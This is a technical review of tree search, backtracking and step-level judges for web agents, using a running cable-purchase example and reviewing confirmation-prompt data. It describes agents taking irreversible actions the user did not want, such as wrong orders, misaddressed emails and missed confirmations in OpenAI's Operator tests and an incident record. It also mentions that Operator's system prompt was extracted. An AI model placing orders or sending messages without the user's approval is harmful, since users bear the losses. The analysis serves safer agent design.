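Dihan and colleagues list 43.3% as AgentOccam's result on GitLab, but *Plan-MCTS* lists it as the result for shopping, and two other sites have similar mix-ups. At least one of the tables must have its columns in the wrong order, so only the averages are safe to compare.

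The comparison between subplans and clicks still holds, since it used the same models and browser setup throughout. But a well-built click-level search did better than subplan search with GPT-4o, and so did an agent with no search tree.

### Subplans without a search

The same-environment comparison doesn't include an agent that uses subplans without searching, so some of the gain may come from breaking the task into parts rather than from search. That would help on a live shop, because an agent can do this without trying several branches.

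Writing a full plan in advance doesn't seem to be enough. Shahnovsky and Dror had GPT-4o-mini plan each WebArena task before its first action and included the plan in every later prompt. This agent completed 36.29% of the tasks, against 38.41% for an agent that chose one step at a time. It was better at carrying out the actions it had announced (89% against 82%), but it completed fewer of the steps that a person had taken on the same task. A model that writes its plan on a shop's home page can't account for a delivery charge that appears at checkout.

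Creating subgoals during the task looks more promising. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an agent, described in *ReAcTree*, that splits a goal into subgoals when it finds the task too complex and hands each one to a separate copy of itself. It can run subgoals in order or try a second one if the first fails, but it never returns to an earlier state. With Qwen 2.5 72B, it completed 61% of tasks in a simulated household, against 31% for an agent that worked through each task in one long sequence. Both agents had a shared memory of where objects were.

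Choi and colleagues avoided tree search because a household robot can't undo actions such as slicing an apple. Their result comes from a kitchen simulator, so it is weak evidence about online shopping, but it suggests that an agent can get much of the benefit of subgoals without ever placing an order as a test.

### Planning errors and execution errors

Searching over subplans helps most when agents fail because they chose the wrong plan, and less when they chose a good plan but clicked the wrong things.

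*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested execution separately from planning by giving agents human-written plans for tasks on live websites. Even with these plans, GPT-5-nano completed every step in only 38.5% of the tasks, and a judge passed 36.4% of the tasks overall. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%. About a third of GPT-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and 32% of its attempts to open an address directly led to pages that didn't exist. These are small, cheap models that worked from text alone, so stronger ones would probably carry out more of the steps.

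One round of replanning helped substantially. The revised plans looked less like the human ones, but agents completed more of the steps in the revised plans because the planner now had some experience of the site. This is decent support for the idea behind Plan-MCTS's repair step, although it doesn't test that step directly.

Aghzal and colleagues also compared plans in ordinary language with plans in PDDL, a formal language for specifying what must be true before each step and what the step changes. The PDDL plans were shorter and easier to carry out. They could also be safer for purchases, since a designer could make "the delivery address is the home address" a condition of placing the order.

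Other studies attribute more of the failures to the agent's decisions. *WebXSkill* (2026) let agents call ready-made skills that each perform several browser actions. In 38% of the failed WebArena runs, the skills worked and the agent went wrong afterwards. In another 36%, the agent didn't use a skill at all. The most common mistake was to complete the steps correctly and then report the wrong answer, which a better choice of subplans wouldn't fix.

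The case for search is stronger on long tasks. *GTA* (2026) examined 100 failures on tasks that required information from several pages. In 90% of them, the agent didn't reach all the pages it needed, and in 40% it stopped too early. The agents also relied heavily on search boxes when they could have followed links. Searching over different routes might find the missing pages.

Many mistakes fit neither category neatly. In one setting of *EgoUseBench* (2026), 90.2% of failures came from matching the user's description to the wrong item on the site. In the cable task, an agent making this mistake would search, filter and sort correctly but then choose a USB-C adapter. The mistake could recur in every branch of the tree if the operator and the judge both misread the product title.

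The mix of errors seems to shift as models improve. *DSAgentBench* (2026) tested agents on data-science work in desktop software. Errors in relating instructions to what was on the screen caused 97–98% of the open models' failures. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled the screen better, and their failures also included errors in reasoning and code. If web agents follow the same pattern, better planning will matter more for strong models than the results for GPT-5-nano suggest.

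Splitting the work between a planner and an operator can introduce errors. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), 85.0% of failures in two puzzle environments involved a mismatch between the planner's and the actor's versions of the current state. On the web, a planner might treat the home address as saved when the operator never pressed "Save". Plan-MCTS reduces this risk by showing both the current page, but that page may not show whether the address was saved.

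### Search and stronger models

Early results only partly support the idea that a more capable model gains less from trying alternatives because it makes fewer bad choices. On VisualWebArena, Koh and colleagues raised the weaker model, Llama 3 70B, by 9.1 points, from 7.6% to 16.7%, and GPT-4o by 7.5 points. On WebArena, GPT-4o gained more, 4.2 points compared with 2.5 for Llama 3. Some of Llama 3's improvement on VisualWebArena came from using GPT-4o as its judge, since it reached only 13.5% with a weaker judge.

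A poorly designed search can also lower an agent's success rate. Dihan and colleagues added a plain tree search to a GPT-4o agent that already proposed several good actions per page. Its success rate on 155 tasks fell from 54.84% to 51.61%, a loss of five tasks. The complete WebOperator system, which has better rules for choosing actions and returning to earlier pages, reached 60.00%. That is eight more tasks than the agent completed without search, a modest gain that could partly be luck.

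*TreeFlex* (2026) reports a more favourable result for read-only tasks. Its system lets a model organise its research as a tree and move between branches. After training, a small Qwen3 model using this tree answered 48.8% of questions correctly on average, 7.3 percentage points more than a trained agent working in a single sequence with the same context limit. Opening documents rarely changes anything, so the agent could explore freely. In the cable task, the agent can do the same until it starts adding items to the cart.

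None of these papers compares search with no search on a frontier model from 2026. The strongest model in the *Plan-MCTS* comparison was GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, and both versions of the agent used search. The comparison therefore shows at most that searching over subplans still worked better than searching over clicks when the model improved.

An agent can also use extra computing power without trying any branch on the site. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), a model proposed five candidate actions at each step, and other model calls, called arbiters, chose one before the browser acted. The agent completed 42.4% of WebArena-Lite tasks with a majority vote, 44.6% with ten arbiters and 42.0% with 20. These differences amount to a few tasks, and the drop at 20 arbiters suggests that more computing power doesn't reliably help.

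The gains are small, but the agent never carries out the candidates it rejects, so this approach is better suited to the last part of the cable task, when "place the order" is one of the five candidates. The designer could search over subplans while the agent compares cables, then switch to choosing before acting at the checkout.

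## Going back to earlier pages and committing to irreversible actions

To try another branch, a search program has to return the browser to an earlier page. Published methods do this fairly well, but they restore pages in the browser without changing the shop's records. The program has to place an order to finish the cable task, and going back won't cancel that order, so it needs a separate rule for when to commit.

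Agents without a search tree go back less often than people do. *Navigating the Infinite Dynamic Web Space* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports backtracking rates of 8–16% for three WebArena agents and 30–50% for people. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from browsing studies published in 2001 and 2007. The paper's agent, HintNavigator, goes back without a tree. A model reviews the earlier actions and writes a hint such as "go back to Marketing", which the agent follows with an ordinary browser action. With Qwen-2.5 72B as the model for both agents, HintNavigator completed 36.5% of WebArena tasks and AgentOccam with its added judge completed 28.6%.

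### Restoring a page from its address

The full replay used by Koh and colleagues is slow because returning to a page six actions deep takes six actions. It also requires a site that can be reset. On a live shop, the program can reopen the home page, but the cart keeps its contents. If the path includes adding a cable to the cart, each return to the checkout page adds another, so after three returns the cart holds four cables.

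An agent can return to an earlier page much more quickly by opening its saved address. WebRollback, the agent introduced in *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), does this. After each action, the model assesses the new page and decides whether to continue or go back. To go back, it picks from a list of all the earlier pages, so it can undo several wrong turns at once. The program then opens the address it recorded for that page.

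Zhang and colleagues compared WebRollback on live websites to an agent without search and to Koh and colleagues' best-first search. They averaged each result over three runs and used GPT-4o to judge success.

| Model and benchmark | No search | Best-first search | WebRollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mind2Web-Live | 20.9% | 21.2% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, WebVoyager | 38.1% | 39.8% | 44.3% |
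| Qwen2.5 72B, Mind2Web-Live | 24.5% | 23.8% | 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, WebVoyager | 49.6% | 48.0% | 51.9% |

WebRollback did best in every row, although some gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. It also jumped between pages less often, for example 5.0 times per task instead of 8.1 with Llama on Mind2Web-Live. Zhang and colleagues suggest that best-first search leaves good pages too early, because a page on the way to the goal may show little sign of leading there. In the cable task, the filtered results might score badly until the agent sorts them by price.

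But an address often leaves out part of the page. Some shops keep the rating filter in the open page, not in the address, so the program would return to the unfiltered results with the 2.8-star cable at the top. A half-filled form would come back empty. An address can also lead to a page that no longer makes sense, such as a checkout page after the order has emptied the cart. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that irreversible changes can make going back much harder or impossible.

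*Branch-and-Browse* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. It loads the closest saved address on the path and replays only the actions after it. To return to the filtered and sorted results, it might load the search results and repeat two clicks. This saves time without losing the filter, but only works safely if the saved address still loads and the repeated clicks do no harm.

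Branch-and-Browse took 12.4 minutes per successful task on WebArena, compared with 20.8 for Koh and colleagues' search. Most of the saving came from sources other than the shorter replay. Removing the program's background evaluation of unexplored pages slowed the agent more than removing the shorter replay did. The times exclude failed tasks, which often got stuck in loops, so they don't measure a user's average wait.

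Whichever method returns the browser to an earlier page, the agent should keep what it learned on the abandoned branch. *Revisable by Design* separates the agent's context, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which it can restore only sometimes. But cutting the context back too far erases what the agent learned. If the agent leaves the checkout page to compare another cable, it still needs to know about the delivery charge and the old office address. *AgentRewind* (2026) keeps such information in a memory of earlier attempts that remains available after the return.

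### Rehearsing the return in a second tab

Dihan and colleagues' WebOperator also loads an address and replays a few actions, but it tests both parts. It marks a page as a checkpoint if the page looks the same after a refresh and has a different address from the page before it. To return to a page, the program opens a second tab, loads the nearest checkpoint and replays the remaining actions there, comparing each page with a snapshot from the first visit. If everything matches, the program closes the old tabs and continues in the new one. Otherwise it closes the new tab, drops the action it was going back to take and chooses another.

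A comparison of whole pages would fail constantly, because advertisements and stock counts change. The program instead looks for the element that the agent used next on its first visit, such as the link to a particular cable, and runs three checks:

1. An element with the same identifier still exists.
2. Its role, label, value and other properties are equivalent.
3. Its surroundings match, including the elements that contain it and their immediate contents.

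These checks would catch a missing link or a disabled button, but they could miss a change further away, such as a cart counter in the page header that has gone from one to two.

Dihan and colleagues write that the comparison happens before each replayed action, but their printed algorithm compares the page after each action. A designer should check before the first action as well, because an unexpected page could have a different button in the same place. Refreshing a page that came directly from a submitted form can submit the form again, so the program should never use the refresh test on an order confirmation.

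The four methods rest on different assumptions:

| Method | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Full replay | Someone can reset the site, and it responds the same way each time | On live sites, where the server keeps every change |
| WebRollback | The address identifies the whole page | When the page depends on typed text, filters or changed records |
| Branch-and-Browse | The nearest address works, and the later actions are safe to repeat | When the page has changed or a repeated action alters a record |
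| WebOperator | The important changes appear near the next element | When pages change constantly or a harmful action passes as safe |

On sites that change constantly, WebOperator's attempts to return to earlier pages may all fail, and Dihan and colleagues note that the search would then only move forward. This is slow but fairly safe, because the program abandons a branch instead of clicking on a page it doesn't recognise.

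Two systems outside the browser give a rough idea of how often going back works. *BEAP-Agent* (2026), which works on desktop tasks, tried to backtrack in 35.8% of them and reached a valid earlier state in 65.5% of its attempts. The rate was above 80% for tasks in the Chrome browser. *PrecogUI* (2026) triggered a recovery in 15.3% of its runs on the GUI-Odyssey benchmark, and 73.1% of those runs succeeded. In 2.4% of all runs, it had to restart the task from its original state, which isn't possible on a live shopping site.

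After a recovery, PrecogUI also has the model propose new actions instead of reusing the old ones. This requires an extra model call but avoids carrying out a plan made for a page that has since changed.

### A second tab shares the same account

The program can close a second tab and lose only scroll positions and typed text. Changes the agent makes on the server from that tab remain after it closes, because both tabs normally share the login, the cart and the payment card. Dihan and colleagues write that rehearsing the return prevents unintended side effects, but it prevents only those inside the browser.

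Suppose a shop's "Add to cart" control is a link that sends a GET request. Both of WebOperator's checks would treat the click as harmless, so the program would keep it in its search tree. If the program later retraced that path in a new tab, it would add a second cable to the cart, and closing the tab wouldn't remove it.

Just loading an address can cause the same problem. When the model proposes an address, WebOperator may first load it in a new tab to see whether it exists. If the address logs the user out, the test also logs them out of the main tab. Branch-and-Browse follows links in the background to prepare pages it may need later, and a link in an account menu might unsubscribe the user from something. Both programs should grade an address before loading it, even as a test.

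A private browser window doesn't solve this, because the agent can't see the saved addresses without the user's login, and logging in means using the real account again. Programs can save and restore the files and processes on the agent's own computer, as *AgentRewind* describes, but they can't restore a shop's server. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds that methods for undoing outside effects such as payments are rarer than any other kind of rollback.

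### How WebOperator commits

WebOperator gives each action in the frontier a score and a class. It generally carries out safe actions first and defers destructive ones. It also defers "stop" until the model has proposed stopping a set number of times.

The frontier normally holds at most four actions. When it overflows, the program first removes actions on pages it can't reliably return to. It then removes every destructive action except the best-scored one, and does the same with stop actions. If it still needs room, it drops the lowest-scored safe actions.

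After a destructive action, the program checks the requests the browser sent. If they confirm a change to persistent state, it marks every earlier page as invalid, empties the frontier and starts a new tree from the current page. The program can no longer replay a path through the purchase, which was how the searches in earlier sections placed repeat orders. The model could still propose buying the cable again from the new page, so the restart doesn't rule out a second order.

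The printed selection procedure stops deferring destructive actions when the frontier overflows or holds more than one of them. A destructive action can then go ahead of safe ones if it has the highest score. Because there is no minimum score, once the safe actions run out, the program will usually carry out the best destructive action it has, even one that the judge scored at 0.2. Later in the run, a limit on the number of destructive actions makes the program more likely to stop, but in the cable task the agent may already have placed the order by then.

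### The cable task under these rules

Here is how the cable task might go:

1. The agent searches, filters, sorts and opens the page for the $6.49 cable. All of these actions pass as safe, provided it clicks the "Search" button instead of pressing Enter.
2. The model proposes "Add to cart" with a score of 0.8 and "Delivery information" with 0.5. The frontier also contains a link to a $6.99 cable, with 0.4. The program defers the cart button and opens the delivery information, which gives only a range of charges.
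3. The program goes back for the $6.99 cable. It loads the results in a second tab, repeats the filter and sort if necessary, and opens the link.
4. The second product page adds another "Add to cart", with a score of 0.6. The frontier now holds two destructive actions, so the program takes the best-scored entry, returns to the $6.49 cable and puts it in the cart.
5. The browser sends a POST request. The program discards the results and both product pages, then starts a new tree from the cart.
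6. The agent reaches the checkout page, which shows the delivery charge and the old office address. It opens the address menu and selects the home address. The model now proposes "Save address" and "Place order", both of which the program classes as destructive.

If "Save address" has the higher score, the program saves the address and continues from the updated page, where the model can propose "Place order" again. If "Place order" scores higher, the program places the order before saving the address, and the cable goes to the office.

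Dihan and colleagues keep one destructive action, arguing that the others become irrelevant when the tree restarts. This works when the actions are orders for two competing cables, but not when one of them saves an address that the agent needs before ordering. A designer should therefore attach conditions to the order, such as "the checkout page shows the home address", and let the agent consider it only when they hold.

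Restarting after "Add to cart" also uses up steps. Suppose delivery for the $6.49 cable costs $4, while a $7.99 cable ships free. The better choice was among the search results, but the program has discarded them, so the agent has to search and filter again within its limit of 20 steps. With the three grades described earlier, the program could treat the cart as cancellable. It would keep the old pages, note that the cart now contains one cable, and remove that cable before adding another.

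### Splitting a subplan before the order

A search over subplans can use the same idea if it splits "finish the checkout" just before the click that places the order. The program would work like this:

1. It stops before the irreversible click and saves the checkout page in the search tree. The judge scores the completed part by itself.
2. It puts the remaining part, "place the order", on a separate list with its conditions: the right cable, the home address and an acceptable total. The exploration formula can't choose anything from this list.
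3. It continues comparing cables. When it is ready to commit, it returns to the checkout page and tests the conditions again, since another branch may have changed the cart.
4. After the order, it discards the old tree, including the visit counts and average rewards. These describe branches that no longer exist.

During the repair step, the program should also check the order history before it allows another purchase. Neither Plan-MCTS nor WebOperator tests this combination, so their success rates don't show how well it would work.

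### How much the search rules helped

Dihan and colleagues added the parts of WebOperator one at a time and tested each version with GPT-4o on 155 WebArena tasks. The percentages correspond to these numbers of completed tasks:

| Version | Success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Several proposed actions per page, no tree search | 54.84% | 85 |
| Plain tree search added | 51.61% | 80 |
| Destructive-action handling and checkpoints added | 51.61% | 80 |
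| Selection rule added | 58.71% | 91 |
| Second-tab replay added | 60.00% | 93 |

The selection rule made the biggest difference: 11 more tasks succeeded with it. This gain could be due to luck, depending on how many tasks changed from failure to success and how many changed from success to failure. A gap this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time if 18 tasks improved and seven got worse, but about 12% of the time if 26 improved and 15 got worse. The published totals don't distinguish these cases.

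With the second-tab replay, the agent completed only two more tasks overall, which is weak evidence that the replay helps. It completed two more on the forum and two more on the store administration site, but two fewer in the shop.

In the row with no net change, adding destructive-action handling and checkpoints gained four forum tasks and lost four map tasks. The map site is read-only, so the handling of destructive actions shouldn't have affected it. Either the checkpoints caused the loss or results vary by about four tasks per site by chance. Three of the 11 tasks gained from the selection rule were also on the map site, so at least part of that gain probably came from something other than holding back destructive actions, such as stopping later.

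Handling destructive actions may still be useful, since a version that prevented several unwanted orders could have the same score of 80 tasks. But the evidence for a shopping agent is weak, because the complete system finished 24 of the 45 shopping tasks, as many as the version without tree search.

WebOperator's success rate on all 812 WebArena tasks rose from 24.4% with a budget of five steps to 48.4% with 15 and 54.6% with 20. The agent backtracked at least once in about 40% of its successful runs, and five times or more in fewer than 3%. Some of the runs in which it backtracked might have succeeded without doing so. WebOperator also gave the model examples from a database of earlier runs on the same sites, which could make its score higher than it would be on an unfamiliar shop.

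Dihan and colleagues tested WebOperator and AgentOccam on 129 tasks on real websites. WebOperator completed 63.57% of them and AgentOccam 48.84%. Only one task was on Amazon and two were on Booking.com. Both agents completed all three, so the test offers almost no evidence about live purchases.

### When to place the order

The agent can learn more by delaying the order, but it eventually has to order, ask the user or stop. The choice depends on the value of a correct order and the harm from a wrong one.

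Let *B* be the benefit of a correct order, *L* the loss from a wrong one and *p* the probability that the order is correct. Stopping is worth 0. Ordering is worth, on average:

pB − (1 − p)L

This is greater than 0 when:

p > L / (B + L)

With *B* = 10 and *L* = 50, the agent should order instead of stopping only if *p* is above 50/60, or about 83%. At *p* = 0.9, ordering is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it beats stopping.

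Asking the user first has a cost *c* for the interruption. If the user always catches a wrong order, asking is worth pB − c. It beats ordering without a question when:

(1 − p)L > c

With *c* = 1, the left side is 0.1 × 50 = 5, so the agent should ask. Asking is worth 8, twice as much as ordering straight away. With these values, asking is the best choice for any *p* between 0.1 and 0.98. The agent should stop if *p* is below that range and order without asking if it is above.

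Users don't always catch mistakes, especially if they have already approved a dozen requests that day. If they catch a wrong order with probability *q*, asking is better than ordering when (1 − p)qL > c. In the example, the user has to notice at least one mistake in five for asking to be worthwhile. This calculation slightly undervalues asking because it leaves out the benefit of the user correcting the order and the agent then completing it.

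The rule also explains why exploring first is worthwhile. If the agent checks the address and compares the totals, which takes only a few harmless clicks, *p* might rise from 0.9 to 0.97. The value of ordering without asking would then rise from 4 to 8.2, though asking would still be slightly better, at 8.7.

A designer can't use the judge's score directly as *p*, because actions scored 0.9 may be right much less than 90% of the time, depending on the judge's error rates. The loss also varies by task. A wrong cable might cost a few dollars to return, while a message to the wrong person could do harm that far outweighs any benefit from sending it.

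### Asking the user

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures about confirmation prompts. For OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company ran its web agent without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, which is close to the 10% error rate in the example above. Eight were easy to reverse within a few minutes. The other five were irreversible to some degree or possibly severe:

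- one email to the wrong recipient
- two cases of removing email labels in bulk
- one medication reminder with the wrong date
- one wrong item in a food delivery order

With five errors in 100 tasks, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%, but it doesn't explain how it got that figure.

The company trained Operator to ask before it finalises actions that affect the outside world. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reproduces instructions that the researcher Johann Rehberger extracted from the product. They require confirmation before the final step of any task with outside effects, including purchases, deletions and messages, but not before adding items to a cart. In the cable task, the agent would ask the user once at the end, rather than each time it tries a cable in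 the cart.

On 607 test tasks in 20 categories of risky action, Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the times it should have. OpenAI later replaced Operator's model with one based on o3, and OpenAI (2025) reports 94% on the same test. The difference is about 12 tasks and may be partly chance. The new version asked before every financial transaction in the test set. If there were about 30 of these (an even share of the 607 tasks), the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%.

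Confirmations would still be valuable in the cable example with a recall of 92%. If the agent orders without asking in the other 8% of cases, the average value is 0.92 × 8 + 0.08 × 4 = 7.68, only slightly below the 8 for an agent that always asks. But this assumes the agent is equally likely to skip the question whether the order is right or wrong. An agent that has misunderstood the task may be more likely to skip it, and that is when the user most needs to be asked.

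The egg purchase recorded by the AI Incident Database was one such case, both the wrong action and a missed confirmation.

OpenAI also uses stricter measures for some tasks. Operator refuses some high-stakes tasks, such as banking transactions, and in a set of artificial test cases it refused 94% of the tasks it should have. On sensitive sites such as email services, it pauses when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. With this "watch mode", the user can catch mistakes that the agent doesn't flag as risky, but having to watch removes much of the convenience of using an agent.

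These figures come from 2025 models, and newer ones may ask for confirmation more reliably. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has sections on confirmations during computer use and on avoiding accidental data loss. Developers using GPT-5.4 can set confirmation policies for different levels of risk, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*. A developer could therefore have a shopping agent ask before every purchase and an agent that tidies a private notebook ask only before deleting something.

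For irreversible actions, it is safer to have the software require the user's confirmation than to rely on the model to ask for it. The software already holds back "Place order", so it can block the click until the user answers. *PrecogUI* likewise recommends explicit user confirmation and application-specific safeguards, because its own error detection isn't designed to authorise transactions. The software still won't request confirmation for an order that its checks have wrongly graded as safe, so the model should keep asking as well.

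The wording of the confirmation question affects how many mistakes the user catches. "Shall I place the order?" gives the user no way to notice the old office address. A better question lists the cable, its rating, the total with delivery and the full address, all taken from the current checkout page. *Task-State Governance* describes a rollback screen that marks the steps the software can't undo, and a confirmation could include the same warning.

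The user may take an hour to answer, and the price or delivery charge may have changed by then. The program should read the checkout page again before it clicks, and ask again if any detail the user approved is different.

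## Scoring an action before it is taken

A judge can pick the best of eight finished solutions to a math problem and discard the rest, but an agent that books eight plane tickets can't return seven of them. *WEB-SHEPHERD* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) uses this contrast to argue that a web agent needs a judge for each step, because a judge of finished runs scores a purchase only after it has been made. If the judge scores five proposed clicks before the browser carries any of them out, only the chosen click reaches the site.

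The argument holds for purchases, messages and deletions, but not for every web task. An agent could look up cable prices eight times without doing harm. Scoring in advance is also harder, since the judge has to predict where a click will lead, whereas Koh and colleagues' judge could evaluate the resulting page.

### How Web-Shepherd works

Kim and colleagues built Web-Shepherd, a process reward model, by training small language models with 3 or 8 billion parameters to score single actions. For the training data, people wrote 851 tasks for 50 websites and recorded the right actions. Other models then proposed alternatives at each step, and rules selected those that looked wrong, such as a click on an unrelated button, as examples of wrong actions. The rules can't guarantee that every action they selected was wrong.

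Kim and colleagues report 40,000 step-level preference pairs, each matching a right action with a rejected one. But they list 9,473 right actions and 30,960 rejected ones, about 40,000 actions in total, so the number of pairs is probably closer to 31,000.

The trained model scores an action in four steps:

1. Before the run starts, it turns the user's instruction into a checklist of subgoals, usually three to five. Related clicks share an item, so two filters become "filter the results". This way an agent that takes an unusual route doesn't lose points for it.
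2. For each proposed action, it reads the instruction, the earlier steps, the current page and the agent's stated reason for the action. It then writes a paragraph of feedback on how well the action serves the checklist.
3. It labels each checklist item "yes", "in progress" or "no".
4. The program looks up the probability that the model gave to each label and combines them into a score.

For a checklist of L items, the score is:

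score = (1/L) · Σ [P(yes) + 0.5 · P(in progress)]

Each assessment of an action adds up the checklist items, counting a finished item as 1, a half-finished one as 0.5 and an untouched one as 0. The program generates five assessments of each action and averages their scores.

### A checklist for the cable task

Suppose the agent is on the checkout page with the $6.49 cable in the cart and the old office address still selected. The model has proposed opening the address menu and placing the order. With a four-item checklist, the judge might give these probabilities:

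| Checklist item | Open the address menu | Place the order |
|---|---|---|
| Find USB-C cables with four stars or more | yes 1.0 → 1.00 | yes 1.0 → 1.00 |
| Choose the cheapest, including delivery | yes 0.6, in progress 0.2 → 0.70 | yes 0.6, in progress 0.2 → 0.70 |
| Select the home address | yes 0.2, in progress 0.8 → 0.60 | yes 0.1, in progress 0.1 → 0.15 |
| Place the order | yes 0.0, in progress 0.2 → 0.10 | yes 0.9, in progress 0.1 → 0.95 |
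| **Mean** | **0.60** | **0.70** |

Clicking "Place order" gets the highest score even though the judge rates the address as probably wrong, because in a mean a high score on one item can offset a low score on another. A single failed item lowers the mean by at most 1/L, which is 0.25 here, and clicking "Place order" raises it by almost that much through the last item.

A more accurate judge might not fix this. If the cable really is the cheapest, the correct labels for placing the order are yes, yes, no and yes, for a score of 0.75. The correct labels for opening the menu are yes, yes, in progress and no, for a score of 0.625.

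The program could instead use the checklist to decide whether to allow the order. For example, it could require each of the first three items to score at least 0.9. In the table, the address and the price comparison both score below that, so the agent would have to deal with them before placing the order. Kim and colleagues didn't test a rule like this.

### WebRewardBench

Kim and colleagues built WebRewardBench to measure how well a judge ranks actions. It contains 776 steps from 220 tasks. Of these steps, 707 come from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded human runs, and 69 from WebArena. Each step has one right action and four rejected ones, which the researchers also checked by hand. The judge ranks a step correctly if it gives the right action the highest score, and a run correctly if it does so at every step.

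These are the results on the WebArena part when the judges received text only:

| Judge | Steps ranked correctly | Runs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini with a checklist | 39.1% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o with a checklist | 53.6% | 15.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a checklist | 37.7% | 5.0% |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | 85.5% | 60.0% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 95.7% | 85.0% |

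In their introduction, Kim and colleagues compare Web-Shepherd's 85.0% with GPT-4o-mini's 5.0%. But Web-Shepherd had a checklist and GPT-4o-mini didn't, so GPT-4o-mini's 15.0% with a checklist is the fairer comparison. Without a checklist, GPT-4o-mini also got fewer steps right than the 20% expected from random choices. Tied scores may be part of the reason, since it rated actions on a coarse scale from 1 to 5.

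The WebArena part seems to contain only 20 runs. All its run scores are multiples of 5%, and the percentages on the three Mind2Web parts fit 40, 39 and 121 runs, which leaves 20 of the 220. The 8B model therefore ranked 17 of 20 runs correctly, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. GPT-4o-mini's scores of 5% and 15% correspond to one and three runs. Web-Shepherd's advantage is too large to be luck, but its exact size is uncertain.

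Results were weaker on the larger Mind2Web parts. The 8B model ranked 80.4–85.9% of steps and 51.3–61.2% of runs correctly, and no prompted model got more than 15.4% of runs right on any part.

WebArena runs in the benchmark are also short, at about 3.5 steps each, while the cable task takes about eight. If errors were independent, a judge that is right on 95.7% of steps would rank all eight correctly about 70% of the time, and one with the Mind2Web accuracies would do so only 17–30% of the time. Some of those errors would be harmless, such as preferring a scroll to a filter, but WebRewardBench counts them the same as preferring a wrong order.

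Kim and colleagues supplied the checklists for these tests. When the 8B model wrote its own, its score on the WebArena part fell only slightly, to 80.0% of runs.

Using probabilities instead of labels matters much more. Two actions often get the same labels, and the probabilities help to separate them. Averaged over the four parts of the benchmark, the 8B model ranked 14.8% of runs correctly when the program used the labels from a single assessment, 48.2% when it used the probabilities instead, and 63.7% when it also averaged five assessments.

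### Using the scores to choose actions

Kim and colleagues then used the scores to guide an agent through 165 WebArena tasks. At each step, they sampled 20 outputs from GPT-4o-mini, kept the five most common actions and carried out the one with the highest score. They call this tree search, but the agent never returns to an earlier page to try another branch, which makes the method easier to use on a live shop.

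| Judge | Success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.64% | 39 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 15.75% | 26 |
| GPT-4o-mini with a checklist | 24.24% | 40 |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | 32.12% | 53 |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 34.55% | 57 |

Using the 8B model as the judge gains 10.9 points over an agent with no judge and 10.3 points, or 17 tasks, over GPT-4o-mini prompted with a checklist. The abstract mistakenly gives 10.9 points as the gain over GPT-4o-mini.

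The agent did worse with a bad judge than with no judge. It completed 13 fewer tasks when GPT-4o-mini scored its actions without a checklist. When GPT-4o was the agent, GPT-4o-mini's scores lowered its success rate from 31.52% to 26.67% even with a checklist, while Web-Shepherd 8B's scores raised it to 39.39%.

On the 46 shopping tasks, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed 10 without a judge, 12 with the 8B model as the judge and 15 with the 3B model. Compared with their overall results, the 8B model helped less on shopping and the 3B model helped slightly more, but differences of a few tasks could easily be due to chance.

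The written feedback can help even when the agent has no other candidates to choose from. In another test, the agent revised its proposed action up to twice whenever the score fell below that of the previous step. With feedback from the 8B model, it completed 46 tasks instead of 39. The agent revises before it clicks, so it can change "Place order" to "Save address" without sending anything to the shop.

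Kim and colleagues list three common errors, and each could affect a purchase:

- The judge misjudges what an action will lead to. In one case, it gave a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the "Save" button.
- It misreads the page or overlooks earlier steps, so the agent repeats itself. A repeated search is harmless, but a repeated order isn't.
- It invents a feature in the checklist, such as a filter the site doesn't have. The agent can never complete that item.

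Cost is a major reason to train a small judge. Kim and colleagues estimate that tree search with GPT-4o over WebArena's 812 tasks costs about $14,000, or $17 per task. Their figures for scoring 1,000 cases are $4.67 with the 3B model, $43.57 with GPT-4o-mini and $435.74 with GPT-4o. Prices have since changed, and newer general models may be better judges than the ones compared here.

### Adding up the scores of equivalent actions

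WebOperator, by Dihan and colleagues, uses the same checklist method, but with GPT-4o as the judge instead of a specially trained model. GPT-4o also writes the checklist and proposes up to three actions per page, each from a different prompt. One prompt might include more of the agent's history, and another examples from earlier runs.

The prompts often lead to the same action, so the program merges equivalent actions and adds their scores. In Dihan and colleagues' example, the model proposes actions A, B and C, with scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4. A and C are equivalent, so the merged action scores 0.8, which is higher than B's score.

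If *n* equivalent actions have an average score of *m*, the merged score is:

merged score = n · m

An action that the model proposes twice gets the same boost as one that the judge scores twice as high. The judge scored B higher, but the program selected the other action because more prompts produced it.

Adding the scores of matching proposals makes some sense, because agreement between prompts with different information is weak evidence that the action is right. But all the proposals come from the same model, so they can share a mistake. At the checkout, two prompts might each lead to "Place order" with a score of 0.4, and a third to "Save address" with 0.5. "Place order" then gets a combined score of 0.8, perhaps because both prompts left out the fact that the selected address is an old office.

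Merged scores also can't be read as probabilities, since three equivalent actions at 0.4 add up to 1.2. Merging also distorts comparisons between pages. An action can score up to 3 on a page where all three prompts produce equivalent actions, but no higher than 1 on a page where they produce three different good ones.

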